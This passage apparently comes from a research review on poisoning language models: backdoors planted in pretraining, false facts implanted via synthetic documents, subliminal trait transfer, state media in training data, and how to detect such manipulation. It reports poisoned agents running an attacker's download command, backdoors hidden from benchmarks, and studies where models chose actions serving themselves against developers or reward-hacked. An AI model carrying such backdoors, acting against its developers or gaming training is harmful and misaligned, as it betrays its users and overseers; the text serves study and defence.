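A small invented model shows what this explanation requires. Suppose that each poisoned document strengthens the backdoor by an amount η, and each training step on clean text removes a small fraction λ of its strength. If N poisoned documents arrive evenly over D steps, the final strength is

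η × N × (1 − e^(−λD)) / (λD).

When λD is much smaller than 1, the last factor is close to 1, and the strength depends only on the count N. When λD is large, the strength is about η × N / (λD), which depends on the share N/D. The strength of the same backdoor can therefore depend on the count in a short run and on the share in a long one.

If λD = 0.01, the factor is 0.995. A corpus 20 times as large gives 0.906, a difference an experimenter probably wouldn't notice. Another twentyfold increase gives 0.245, and the backdoor loses almost three-quarters of its remaining strength. So even if the number of planted documents needed is constant across the corpora researchers have tested, that doesn't guarantee it stays constant at ten or a hundred times that size. Pythia's backdoor faded more and more slowly instead of losing a fixed fraction at each step, and this pattern would delay the change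 until corpora were larger.

Another conjecture, which Souly and colleagues raise, is that larger models learn from fewer examples, and that this offsets the extra clean text. Their main experiment can't rule this out because the larger models were also trained on more data. At a fixed model size, they varied the pretraining corpus only fourfold, from half the usual amount to double. Training a 600-million-parameter model on 260 billion tokens would separate the effect of model size from that of corpus size. The fine-tuning runs did vary clean data a hundredfold for the same model, but that model could already write German or answer a harmful question, and only had to link that ability to a trigger.

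Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy*, offer a mathematical reason why a model should need so little poisoned data to learn a backdoor. They analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in a chosen direction (the trigger), and relabels them as the other class.

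If the neuron can only draw a straight boundary, training tilts the boundary in proportion to πα, where π is the amount of poison and α is the trigger's strength. At test time the trigger moves a point by α, so the total push scales with πα². If the neuron can also learn a curved feature from the data, it develops a detector for the trigger's direction, and the push scales with πα⁴. With one hundredth of the poison, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong in the straight-line case, but only 3.2 times as strong in the curved one. In small networks trained on simple image sets, attackers had the same advantage against models that learn their own features.

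This makes poisoning easier at low rates, but it doesn't make the required number of poisoned examples constant. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the clean data grows 22-fold, as it does between the smallest and largest models in the pretraining experiment at 20 tokens per parameter, the poisoning rate π falls 22-fold. The trigger would then have to be 2.2 times as strong in the curved case and 4.7 times as strong in the straight one. The toy model also measures a trigger's strength by how far it moves a point, and it is unclear how that measure would apply to a string of characters in a document.

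### Survival through post-training

The 72 models with gibberish backdoors never went through post-training, so that experiment didn't test whether 250 documents would affect a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues did simulate post-training on the models with German backdoors, by training them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. This test favours the developer, because the examples directly train away the planted behaviour, which a real developer wouldn't know to target.

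Hu and colleagues planted a harmful behaviour in pretraining data and tested it through a complete training pipeline. The behaviour was to run a command that downloads and starts the attacker's program. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text each, at a poison rate of 0.1%. They then trained each model on clean data to be an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer, using supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

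The researchers compared two kinds of trigger, a rare string and a file path. The file path is ordinary text that the victim's own request can supply. Each cell of the table gives the average success rate of three models after all post-training, with their range in brackets. An attack on a prompt counts as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
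|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

The average rises with model size for both triggers, but the ranges are wide and overlap for most neighbouring sizes. Counting each attempt separately, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command in 50.9% of attempts with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. The ordinary trigger worked equally well on file paths that never appeared in the poison, so the model had learned the general pattern and not just specific examples.

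These figures come from poisoned documents that state the link between trigger and command as fact in ordinary prose, much as other work implants false beliefs. Documents that imitated chats, as Zhang and colleagues' had, did much worse. At 4 billion parameters, they reached 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and almost nothing with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest, without having tested it directly, that post-training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but leaves background knowledge alone.

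Post-training made the backdoor more visible. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's average success rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining, when it had not yet learned the agent's format, to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The rate barely changed after preference training (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore greatly underestimate how often the backdoor works.

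Models that went through the same pipeline without poison never produced the attacker's command, with or without a trigger, which links the behaviour to the poison. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of command-line tasks. They produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to versions of the attack prompts without the trigger.

Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a group of general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all post-training, the poisoned models got the first token of the correct command right in 67.2% of tasks and the whole command right in 11.5%, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean model.

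### Where the small counts failed

A poison rate of 0.1% in those runs meant roughly 500,000 short documents, so Hu and colleagues also trained models with far fewer. Using the prose design, the rare trigger and a 100-billion-token corpus, they cut the rate for the 4-billion-parameter model to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. After post-training, the attack succeeded on 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%) and in about 22 of 32,000 individual attempts. It never succeeded on the same tasks without the trigger. They describe this as a backdoor that weakens sharply but persists. The result is evidence that some effect remains, but it comes from a single run.

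They also trained models on corpora scaled to model size, as in the 2025 experiment. The table shows the success rate for the rare trigger after all post-training, with one run per cell.

| Parameters | Corpus | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.0% | not run | 20.8% |
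| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | not run | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The column for 50,000 documents doesn't fit the idea that an attack needs either a constant number of planted documents or a constant share of the training data. The same number of documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, and as their share fell from 0.07% to 0.025% to 0.01%, the success rate rose and then fell. Each cell is a single run, and results varied widely between seeds in the earlier table, so chance could explain the whole pattern.

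The attack failed in all five runs with 250 documents, including those that used the ordinary trigger on all three model sizes. With 2,500 documents, the ordinary trigger had no effect after post-training on either of the two smaller models. These failures include the run with the lowest poison rate tested, 0.00005%.

The amount of planted text doesn't explain most of the difference from the gibberish result. The 2,500 short documents in the 4-billion-parameter run contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that worked at every size in 2025. The corpus of 100 billion tokens was also within the range tested in 2025. But the agents had to learn one exact command and retain it through three stages of post-training, and the experiments don't show which of these requirements made the attack so much weaker. The raw pretrained models couldn't yet act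 as agents, so a low score at that stage doesn't show whether the model had failed to learn the link.

### From these models to frontier models

No single experiment has shown that a few hundred documents could backdoor a frontier model, and the claim combines results from separate experiments. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant across model sizes for two behaviours, producing gibberish and switching language. They chose these harmless behaviours because they could measure them without post-training. Producing gibberish only requires the model's output to become incoherent. They leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison, and the failures with 250 documents suggest that it may need much more. They also say that they have not demonstrated a successful attack from planted text to finished product.

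All three pretraining studies scatter the poison at random through the corpus, which an outsider can't arrange. Some developers now finish pretraining with a phase that gives extra weight to high-quality data, and Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how this phase would affect poisoning. If it works like the clean training that followed the poison in Pythia, it would weaken a backdoor. An attacker whose documents landed in the final phase would have an advantage, although the learning rate is usually low by then.

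An attacker also has to get the documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues estimate that one planted comment in 700 to 800 gets through. At that rate, planting 250 documents would take about 175,000 to 200,000 attempts, which a spammer could manage, while planting the 500,000 documents in the agent experiments would take about 350 to 400 million. Rewriting web text also removes gibberish more reliably than false claims in prose. The denial-of-service backdoor needs the fewest documents but relies on gibberish, while the prose design has so far needed far more documents to have a strong effect.

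Model size is the hardest condition for these experiments to reproduce. The largest model in these studies has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, while large developers train on trillions. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because attack success rose with model size in every configuration at the 0.1% poisoning rate. Those models were all trained on the same corpus, so more data doesn't explain the increase, but the largest was only seven times the size of the smallest. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of size in only one of their four attacks.

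Larger models might learn rare associations more easily, and might also get much heavier post-training than any model in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers test this by planting harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several poison rates, and checking which ones remain at the end of training. A developer could add a few hundred documents with these backdoors to a planned run at almost no extra cost.

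## Text that changes beliefs and traits without a trigger

The backdoors in the pretraining experiments take effect only when the trigger is present. Planted text can also change a model more generally, by shifting what it treats as true or how it tends to behave. Zhang and colleagues' third attack did this by biasing models towards one product or a false claim. The attacker doesn't have to get a trigger to the victim, because anyone who asks about the subject can get the altered answer, but that includes the model's developer, which is a drawback for the attacker.

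Hu and colleagues planted their most effective backdoor by stating a rule as fact in ordinary prose. Research on false beliefs uses similar prose, but the statements apply in every context, with no trigger needed.

### False facts in synthetic documents

In synthetic document fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model on thousands of machine-written documents that all take some statement for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) adapted an earlier version of the method by Rowan Wang and others to test how deeply a model believes a fact learned this way. For each false fact, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, such as one where bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then wrote news articles, textbook passages and academic papers set in that world. The researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter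 Llama 3.3 on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages helped keep the model from bringing up the false fact in unrelated answers.

They did this for 24 false facts, one at a time. Some were invented events set after the model's training data ended, and others were set shortly before. A third group were plausible technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. The last group contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

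"Belief" here means a pattern in the model's answers and representations. A model that only repeats a sentence shows little of that pattern, so Slocum and colleagues tested whether the false fact affected other tasks. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. The fine-tuned models usually relied on the false fact in tasks like these, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. Models that had only read the false fact in their instructions also did so. AlphaEdit, which directly edits specific associations inside a model, mostly failed to produce these indirect effects.

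Models fine-tuned on a false fact mostly kept to it when challenged, while models given it through instructions often gave it up. In one test, the researchers told each model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns. Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering, was about as likely to give the false answer after 1,200 tokens of reasoning as after none. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but it still settled on 450°F.

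Belief in the least plausible facts was brittle. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law. The results for events after the training cutoff are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers picked surprising real events. The original model often rated the invented version, in which the event never happened, as more likely too.

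Linear probes gave similar results. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter kind of probe, trained on other implanted facts in a smaller model, still identified most of the false implanted facts. It missed all the invented events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before.

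These experiments were not attacks, and an attacker would find their conditions hard to match, because half of the documents in each run were about the false fact and no clean training followed. The results show that a model can absorb a false fact thoroughly, but give little idea of how many documents an outsider would have to plant in a pretraining corpus. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents worked much better than paraphrases of one description, so an attacker who could only post the same text many times would probably be less effective.

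*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about a single fact with a model that had learned to accept whatever facts its prompt contained. The beliefs from the prompt were stronger than plain instructions could produce, but they gave way more easily than the fine-tuned beliefs when a user pushed back over several turns. Web search results also reach a model through its prompt, so a false claim found by search may be easier to argue away than one learned in training.

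### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining text contains a lot about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on their makers. A model that learns from this text how an "AI assistant" behaves may behave that way when a developer tells it that it is one. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI.

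The researchers used a blocklist to remove text about AI from one model's data, which took out 9.3% of the main corpus, and replaced it with other web text. Two other models received the unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's documents described AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems behaving well in the same situations. They then gave every model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own interests against those of its developers. The table shows how often each model chose that action before any post-training. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks.

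| Pretraining text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones, and only the good examples' effect carried over to scenarios the documents hadn't covered. Part of the difference may come from the test, where a model that picks between two actions at random scores 50%. The model trained on ordinary text already scored close to that, and the bad examples added six points, bringing it to about 50%. The test also has models choose between two written answers, and they may act differently as agents with real tools.

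Post-training reduced the differences but did not remove them. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on bad behaviour early may make it easier for post-training to correct, but they report that other ways of adding such text left a lasting increase in bad behaviour. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of training gave most of their benefit.

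This would be hard for an outsider to carry out as an attack. The synthetic text came to nearly 15 million documents, about half for each of the two models. Graf and colleagues estimate that one planted comment in 700 to 800 gets through, so planting 7.4 million would take more than 5 billion attempts. Developers can use the effect much more easily, and some already do so deliberately. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the values a developer wants them to have. Two models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

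In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that only discuss a model's tendency to cheat on its training tasks, without showing examples, can make the model cheat more or less often (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*).

### Traits passed on through unrelated text

In all of these experiments, a person who read the documents could tell what they were about. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also acquire a trait from text that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. It occurs in distillation, where a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. For example, researchers instruct the teacher to love owls and ask it to continue a list of random numbers. They filter out everything except numbers, fine-tune the student on the lists, and ask for its favourite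 animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Other traits, such as a broad tendency to misbehave, also passed through number lists.

The explanation offered by Cloud and colleagues is a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights. Its core needs only a few lines. Suppose that one small training step has given the teacher a trait by moving its weights from θ to θ + δ. Let J be the table of how much each of the model's outputs on the number task changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs on that task have then changed by about Jδ. The student starts at θ and learns to copy those outputs. If the penalty is half the squared error, its first step, with learning rate η, is

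η JᵀJδ.

The overlap between this step and the teacher's is their dot product,

δ · (η JᵀJδ) = η |Jδ|²,

which is a square and so never negative. Since δ was the direction that strengthened the trait in the teacher, the student's step strengthens it too. The only exception is when Jδ is zero, meaning that the teacher's new trait left no mark on the number task at all.

An invented model with two weights shows why it matters that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights moved by (0.3, 0.1), and the output on the number task changes by the first weight's movement plus twice the second's, which gives 0.5. The student is trained only to match that 0.5. Gradient descent moves its weights in the ratio 1 to 2 and stops when they have moved by (0.1, 0.2), which also gives 0.5. The overlap with the teacher's movement is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.05, half of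 the 0.1 that a full copy would have. For a student with different starting weights, the output might instead change by twice the second weight's movement minus the first's. Its weights would move by (−0.1, 0.2), and the overlap would be −0.01. If the trait still lies in the direction of the teacher's movement, this student has moved slightly away from it.

The theorem covers one small training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studies the whole process in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher trained on the digits. The student started from the same initial weights and trained only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, it classified an average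 of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

The student's steps overlapped only very slightly with the digit-learning direction (average cosine similarity 0.0075), but the overlap was positive in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the spare outputs just as well. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) also attributes the transfer in such networks to the common starting weights. The guarantee weakens as the teacher moves further from its starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that a larger change makes the teacher easier to distinguish from that starting point but can reduce the share of the change the student recovers.

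The theorem fits the language model experiments less well. A teacher instructed to love owls has the same weights as the student, so there is no δ for the student to follow. Training has to turn the effect of the instruction into a change in the student's weights, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

### How reliable the transfer is

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a model could pass on a trait by paraphrasing ordinary sentences without changing their meaning. They told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects, while a second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. They then trained another copy on 10,000 of the paraphrases. Its preference for dolphins rose by 19 points compared with a model trained on paraphrases written without those instructions, and its preference for eagles rose by 11. Wolves and elephants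 gained two or three points, and the small gain for owls could have been chance.

The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. A filter for insults would remove all of this data, which a filter for praise of dolphins would miss entirely.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect, with widely varying results. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) found it with number lists in Qwen2.5-7B, more weakly in Gemma 3 4B, and hardly at all in Ministral 8B. In the most extreme case, the Qwen student named one politician in 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of an ordinary teacher. But for elephants, dogs and tigers, students of a teacher with a preference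 for the animal named it less often than the control did. Lists of chess moves transmitted preferences less effectively than number lists.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the transfer also depends on how the student is trained. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains small additions to them, and its rank sets how complex those additions can be. In their tests on open models, the transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

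It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A student of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in its fine-tuning and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before fine-tuning. Another student, fine-tuned under a different system prompt, did so in 98% of answers with that prompt and 1% with Qwen's usual one. The system prompt acted much like a trigger, so at least some of the apparently general change of preference in these experiments is tied to text that happened to be present during training.

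The title of that paper overstates the case a little, because Kitkana and Arora trained all the weights of their digit network and still saw transfer, so LoRA can't be necessary everywhere. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how its service fine-tuned the models in the strongest early results. Still, transfer is fragile, which makes it a poor tool for an outsider, who would need text from a model with the victim's starting weights and thousands of examples undiluted by other data. Developers who train new models on the output of their own older ones come much closer to those conditions. If an older model has been manipulated, its faults could pass to its successors through data that looks harmless.

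### State media in training data

The best evidence of such influence outside the laboratory concerns governments that control their press. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language documents. That is roughly 41 times the number that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

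The researchers tested the effect of such text by continuing the pretraining of Llama-2-13b on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where no effect would give about 50%. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems. Web search played no part in this result, because the researchers changed only the training text. However, the added training text was concentrated, whereas a full corpus would mix these documents with much more Chinese text from other sources.

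The evidence on commercial models is indirect. They completed distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as phrases from the general web, so the phrases were probably in their training data. In 75% of comparisons, human raters judged the answer to a Chinese prompt more favourable to China than the answer to the same prompt in English. The nine raters didn't know which answer was which. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language favoured the government more where the press was less free.

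Those comparisons can't isolate the effect of state media. Censorship also shapes what ordinary people write in Chinese, and developers may train a model to answer political questions differently in different languages. Waight and colleagues describe the cross-country result as correlational, and they rely on the Llama experiment to show that training text can cause the shift.

### Influence through live search

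A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false claim it finds there without any change to its weights, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show that its training data was poisoned. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by giving models state media articles from various countries along with questions about territorial disputes. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose articles the model had received. English-language articles, which governments write for foreign readers, had the strongest effect.

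People easily confuse the two routes, as with the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in dozens of languages. Many commentators suspect that its purpose is to feed AI systems, since few people read it. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Several cited its pages, which suggests they found them through live search. Maxim Alyukov and other academics later found a rate of only about 5%, and argued that chatbots used the network mostly when reliable sites had written little on the question. Neither audit showed that the network had changed a model's weights.

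Concern about Russian state propaganda has led at least one developer to filter its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian-language web text for propaganda. They also filtered it by topic, because Russian law punishes people who contradict the state on certain subjects, so what remains on the web leans towards the official view.

Poison Fountain, a project that became public in January 2026, targets training directly. Its anonymous organisers supply subtly faulty text and code, and ask website owners to serve it to the crawlers that collect data for AI companies. There seems to be no public evidence that it has changed any model. Its aim is closer to indiscriminate poisoning than to planting a belief, and Halder and colleagues' results suggest that a small share of junk does little general damage. Developers can also block a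 source once they recognise its addresses or style.

### When true text outnumbers false text

One objection is that the web contains far more true text than false text on most subjects, so a model trained on both will side with the majority. Some evidence supports this. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models settle conflicts between sources partly by how often each claim appears, and the least plausible facts they tested were the ones that failed under scrutiny.

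The influence of planted text depends on how much text covers the same subject, and the size of the whole corpus is a poor guide to that. If 50,000 pages give the right temperature for baking a cake, an attacker who adds 250 pages with the wrong one supplies 0.5% of the text on the subject. If only ten pages discuss a small company's safety record, the same 250 pages supply 96% of it, and there may be no true text that contradicts them. Nightshade benefits from the same scarcity when it attacks subjects that appear in few pictures. In the data Waight and colleagues studied, state articles made up less than 2% of the Chinese text overall but up to 24% of the text about political leaders and institutions.

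Whole languages can be sparse in this way. In FineWeb, a large public corpus of filtered web pages, Li and colleagues traced only 0.19% of recent English pages to state media of any kind, compared with 17.8% for Uyghur and 7.8% for Belarusian. They classed a little under 60% of the Uyghur state media pages, or about 10% of all Uyghur pages, as coming from outlets whose content a government controls. These outlets belong to more than one government. For example, Li and colleagues class Radio Free Asia, a US broadcaster, as controlled since 2025.

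The balance of training data can also shift without anyone planting text. Among the English state media pages in FineWeb, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump happened mostly because independent broadcasters blocked crawlers while controlled outlets did not. If newspapers and other publishers did the same, future training data would lose accurate text, and a larger share would come from sources that still want to be copied.

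A minority of documents can have more influence than the majority even when both sides are well represented. Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged 9.3% of their corpus as text about AI or similar beings, though much of it may have been only loosely related. Synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the corpus still cut the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. Those documents addressed the tested situations directly and agreed with one another, while the ordinary text mostly discussed other things. An attacker who writes many varied pages about one narrow question would have the same advantage, even on a subject the web covers at length.

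## How to measure whether a model has been manipulated

A model trained on planted pages about one narrow question can answer everything else as it would have without them. Whether a test finds the manipulation depends mostly on which inputs the tester tries and how an unpoisoned model does on them.

### Why benchmarks miss a backdoor

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that a model gets right. If a share q of the test inputs contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is

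(1 − q) × A + q × B,

where A is the accuracy without the trigger and B the accuracy with it. The people who write a benchmark don't know the trigger, so q is zero or close to it, and B hardly counts however low it is. If one input in 10,000 happened to contain the trigger and B were 0% instead of 70%, the score would fall by 0.007 percentage points. Two clean models trained with different random seeds would usually differ by more than that.

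Testing with random inputs works no better. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a language model poisoned during pretraining gave a secret response to a secret prompt, but not to ordinary prompts, random characters or random tokens. Guessing the prompt without some clue is impractical. The vocabulary that Hu and colleagues used has 151,669 tokens, so there are about 3.5 quadrillion possible three-token strings. Trying them all at 1,000 per second would take about 110,000 years.

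### Counting successes

Measuring a backdoor's attack success rate requires knowing the trigger, and the result depends on what counts as a success. Hu and colleagues counted an output only if it contained the attacker's whole command, not if it just mentioned the attacker's address. They then had another model check a sample of these commands, and it judged that 98.5% of those from the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those from the rare one would run.

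Most of Carlini's figures for semi-supervised learning come from eight attempts each. Seven successes in eight is 87.5%, but quite different true rates could have produced it. The lower end of the 95% interval is the rate p at which seven or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

8p⁷(1 − p) + p⁸ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.47.

The upper end is the rate at which seven or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

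1 − p⁸ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.997.

So the attack might work about half the time or nearly always. Comparisons between methods are even less reliable. If an attack succeeds in seven of eight attempts against one method and four of eight against another, a gap at least that large would appear about 28% of the time even if both methods were equally vulnerable.

Extra attempts narrow the interval only if they are independent. Carlini's 1,600 models came from pairing just 40 source pictures with 40 targets, and the choice of source made a big difference, so they provide less information than 1,600 separate pairs would. Putting 1,000 prompts to one model measures that model well but gives little idea of how often the same poison would work on another model. Even if 1,000 independent prompts produce no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

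### At least one success in 32 tries

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce the attacker's command on one try and not on the next. If the success rate per try is p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Hu and colleagues report that the ordinary trigger succeeds at least once in 32 tries 92.7% of the time on their largest agent. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, the success rate per try, p, would be about 8%, since (1 − p)^32 = 0.073. The per-try rate in their appendix is far higher.

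| Trigger | At least one success in 32 tries | Per-try rate if all prompts were alike | Measured per-try rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 10.5% | 0.35% | 1.8% |

The prompts must therefore differ in how often they produce the command. One mixture that fits the first row is 7% of prompts that never produce the command and 93% that produce it 55% of the time. The measured figures are averages over three models, but differences between the models don't explain the gap. The least vulnerable model produced the command in 37.2% of tries, while the highest 32-try figure for any of the three, 96.7%, would imply a rate of only about 10% per try if all prompts were equally likely to produce it.

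The conversion underestimates the average per-try rate when some prompts succeed more often than others, because repeat successes on the same prompt add nothing to the 32-try figure. The lowest average per-try rate compatible with 92.7% is therefore 8%.

The number of tries counted also affects how the triggers compare. The ordinary trigger looks about 9 times as effective as the rare one over 32 tries, but 28 times as effective on a single try. The more relevant comparison depends on how often the agent will encounter the trigger.

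### Showing that the poison was the cause

A high attack success rate doesn't prove that poisoning caused it. BLTO's triggers, for example, mostly worked on CIFAR-10 even with encoders that had never seen any poison. The remedy is a matched clean model, with the same design, clean data and training schedule, tested on the same triggered inputs. The effect of the poison is then

success rate of the poisoned model − success rate of the clean model.

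Clean models essentially never produce a command that contains the attacker's own address, so the single clean run per model size that Hu and colleagues trained is probably enough for comparison. But clean models also show some fondness for owls or some favour towards a government, and the degree varies from run to run. Detecting manipulation of these traits therefore requires several clean runs as well as several manipulated ones.

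Training runs on the same data vary because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that researchers should predict how the data changes the whole distribution of outcomes. They found training examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average. A poison that ruins one run in ten could easily go unnoticed in an experiment with a single seed.

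A dose series, which repeats the experiment with different amounts of poison, can show an effect that a comparison of two amounts would miss. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested language models fine-tuned with 0, 5, 15, 20, 25 or 50 poisoned examples. Among 21 phrases tried on each model, including the real trigger, the highest success rate was 2%, 2%, 28%, 53%, 100% and 100%, respectively. Comparing only 0 with 5 examples would have suggested that the poison was harmless, and comparing only 25 with 50 that the amount made no difference. A success rate that climbs steadily with the dose is also hard to attribute to chance.

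In the same experiment, the average success rate over all 21 phrases was about 30% with 25 or more poisoned examples, so several phrases besides the trigger must have worked. A tester who doesn't know the trigger might find such a backdoor by trying phrases similar to it.

### Linear and nearest-neighbour probes

A linear probe gives each class a column of weights in a table B. It assigns a picture x to the class i with the highest score,

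(f(x)ᵀB)ᵢ,

where f(x) is the encoder's representation. HaoChen and colleagues define the linear probe error as the smallest share of mistakes that any choice of B can achieve, after a vote over many augmented versions of each picture.

A nearest-neighbour probe classifies a new picture without fitting any weights. It finds the k labeled pictures whose representations have the highest cosine similarity to the new one and predicts the most common class among them. If k is 5 and the nearest pictures to a fox with the trigger are four badgers and one fox, the probe predicts "badger". Because the prediction depends only on nearby representations, the probe can detect a small group of misplaced pictures that a single straight boundary has to classify the same way as everything around them.

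Like benchmarks, both probes miss a backdoor if the tester uses only clean pictures. Carlini and Terzis found that even with triggered pictures, a linear probe can miss a backdoor that works when the same encoder is used another way.

Probes have had one striking success on a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and others on a "sleeper agent", a model whose makers had trained it to misbehave only when the prompt gave a certain year. They computed a direction u from examples that contained neither the trigger nor the misbehaviour. They then scored each prompt by

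h(x) · u,

where h(x) is the model's internal state at the last token. The score picked out the prompts that would set off the misbehaviour. It can flag a triggered prompt when one arrives, but it gives no help in finding the trigger beforehand. The makers had also installed this backdoor deliberately by fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to one that a few hundred web pages planted in pretraining.

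### How representations are spread

Two measures that Wang and Isola proposed in 2020 need no labels. With every representation scaled to length 1, they are

alignment = average of |f(x) − f(x⁺)|²,

uniformity = log of the average of exp(−2 |f(x) − f(y)|²),

where x and x⁺ are two views of one picture, and x and y are two random pictures. Lower is better for both. Good alignment means that matched views are close together, and good uniformity that the pictures as a whole are well spread out.

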